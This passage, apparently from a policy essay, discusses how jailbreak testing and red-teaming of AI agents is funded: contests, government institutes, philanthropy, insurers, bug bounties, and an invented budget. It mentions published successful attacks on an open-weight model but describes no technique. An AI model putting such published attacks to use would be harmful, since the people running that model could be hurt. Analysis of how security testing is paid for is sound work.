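Gray Swan also has to maintain a supply of testers. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people belong to the contest's online community, and Fredrikson said the number would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them interested. The new platform offers training certificates and runs beginners'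 challenges between major competitions. A sponsor who pays only for prizes is relying on somebody else to pay for training testers and keeping them involved.

### Governments

The best argument for public funding is that taxpayers include the bystanders whom a severe jailbreak could hurt. Another is that a government institute has no product to protect.

A government testing center's budget may depend on politics. In the US, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts the previous year's allocation for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at $10 million, about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST. For fiscal 2027, NIST plans to increase the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, even though the budget request would cut the agency's laboratory programs from about $844 million to $729 million. One stated purpose of the expansion is to help America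 dominate the AI market, which could make it awkward for the center to publish damaging results about American models.

The UK institute has far more money. DSIT (2025), the government department responsible for it, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October but didn't specify the period it covers. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year. These sums cover research and technical standards as well as testing, and neither government has published how much it spends on attacking systems that are already in use.

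Developers can contribute to public programs, but this may create a conflict of interest. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the UK institute's Alignment Project, which has over £27 million in funding. OpenAI's pledge is for alignment research, but if the institute came to rely on similar gifts for its tests, it might find it harder to report a bad result about the donor.

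### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for tests that no company wants, such as a public ranking of which companies have the weakest safeguards. The testing nonprofit FAR.AI has published such a ranking, and its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* shows that philanthropy can fund work on a fairly large scale.

According to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, the organization charges developers market rates where practical, so that donations don't subsidize private companies, and limits their payments to 10% of its yearly revenue. It therefore needs at least $9 from other sources for every $1 it accepts from developers. The limit protects FAR.AI's independence, but it also means that developers can't always buy more of its testing when they need it.

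FAR.AI keeps the right to publish non-confidential insights. It may delay disclosing a flaw until the developer has fixed it, but not to protect a company from competitive harm. Nondisclosure agreements often prevent it from discussing tests done before release, but it refuses any contract that would restrict what it can say about publicly available models. These terms make it better suited to public testing after release than before. Its clients still decide whether to act on what it finds.

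### Customers and insurers

A large customer can make testing a condition of sale. A developer that would otherwise lose a $5 million contract has good reason to pay for a $60,000 test, regardless of who would suffer the harm it might prevent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments make its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of buying AI systems. Payment card rules already work similarly, requiring businesses that handle cards to arrange regular penetration tests.

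An insurer that pays for losses has a similar reason to require tests. But to set a fair premium, it needs records of how often agents fail and what the failures cost, and companies publish few such records. A policy with a $10 million limit would also give the insurer little reason to care whether an attack does $20 million of damage or $10 billion.

Unlike direct funding, a testing requirement can let the company under test choose and pay a lenient tester. The customer or insurer should therefore specify who may do the test and how many hours it must last, and should receive the full results.

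### Why bounties need other money around them

A bounty pays researchers only for the flaws they find, so many will stop looking once the easy ones are gone, which is when the developer most needs to know whether any remain. Researchers also have little reason to study an old model once it no longer qualifies for a reward.

Staff then need to check the reports. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours, and some projects now receive hundreds at once. Two hundred reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of one person's work. The load is also hard to predict. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were wrong or of low quality.

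The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund for open-source software, had the further problem of paying mostly for discovery. Slashdot reports that 80% of its payouts went to people who found vulnerabilities and 20% to repair. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, or only about $110,000 a year across all the projects it covered. When it paused in 2026, Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explained that the project had to stop paying rewards. Node.js volunteers still accept and check reports.

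### An illustrative budget

The company with the email agent could combine several kinds of testing. The figures below are invented, except for the time per report, which is the middle of the range in Axios. Every hour of labor costs $100.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts on retainer | Six tests of 600 hours each | $360,000 |
| Automated tests | $200 of computing a day and 1,000 staff hours | $173,000 |
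| Bounty rewards | 20 valid reports at $2,500 each | $50,000 |
| Triage | 400 reports at five hours each | $200,000 |
| Repair and retesting | 4,000 staff hours | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,183,000** |

Rewards make up about 4% of the total cost, and triage and repair together make up half. Paying only for a bounty and triage would cost $250,000, but nobody would have time to fix the 20 valid findings, and in a month with few or no reports the company wouldn't know whether anyone had searched.

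Moving money from the experts to the bounty would probably be a poor use of it. When Google raised its average payment by 177%, it received 37% more findings. The same response here would bring seven more valid reports a year but raise the cost of rewards from $50,000 to $190,000. The extra $140,000 would pay for more than two expert tests, which would also produce a record of hours worked. Triage looks like a better place to save money. If software that replays each report halved the time staff spend on triage, the company could afford another 1,000 hours of repairs.

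The retainer should pay for agreed hours whether or not the experts find anything, and it should run for at least a year so that the company can't cancel it after one embarrassing result. Once the company has had time to fix the flaws, the experts should be free to publish how many they found and how many hours they worked.

Few small businesses could spend $1.2 million on one agent. Twenty businesses that use the same product could each pay $18,000 to share the expert tests, though each would still have to test its own permissions. The supplier should pay to repair any flaw in the underlying model.

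### Models that nobody looks after

Some models have no obvious payer. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from copies that others run and can't repair them, and a company that has closed can't pay. Testing these models is still useful, because the people who run them can use the results to decide what to block and when to stop using the model.

While businesses sell access to an open-weight model, they are the fairest source of money for testing it, because they earn revenue from it and can put filters around it. People who run private copies pay nobody, so a government institute or a donor would have to cover the rest of the cost for widely used or dangerous models.

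The 2026 competition shows that rivals will sometimes pay for testing. Its sponsors funded attacks on open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, none of which Dziemian and colleagues name as partners. But the organizers published 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, choosing ones that worked on none of the closed models. Researchers can use these attacks to improve defenses, but the choice protected the closed models' users and not people running Qwen.

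A developer could instead set money aside when it releases the weights. At $60,000 a test, two tests a year for five years would cost $600,000. An independent trustee should hold the money, so that the tests continue if the developer loses interest or goes bankrupt. The trustee should also name a successor in case it closes, as the Meridian Institute did. This would be a small expense for a large developer but could stop a university from releasing a model, so it makes sense only for models capable enough to do serious harm.

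A discontinued model that ran only on its developer's servers needs no fund once the developer has shut it down.
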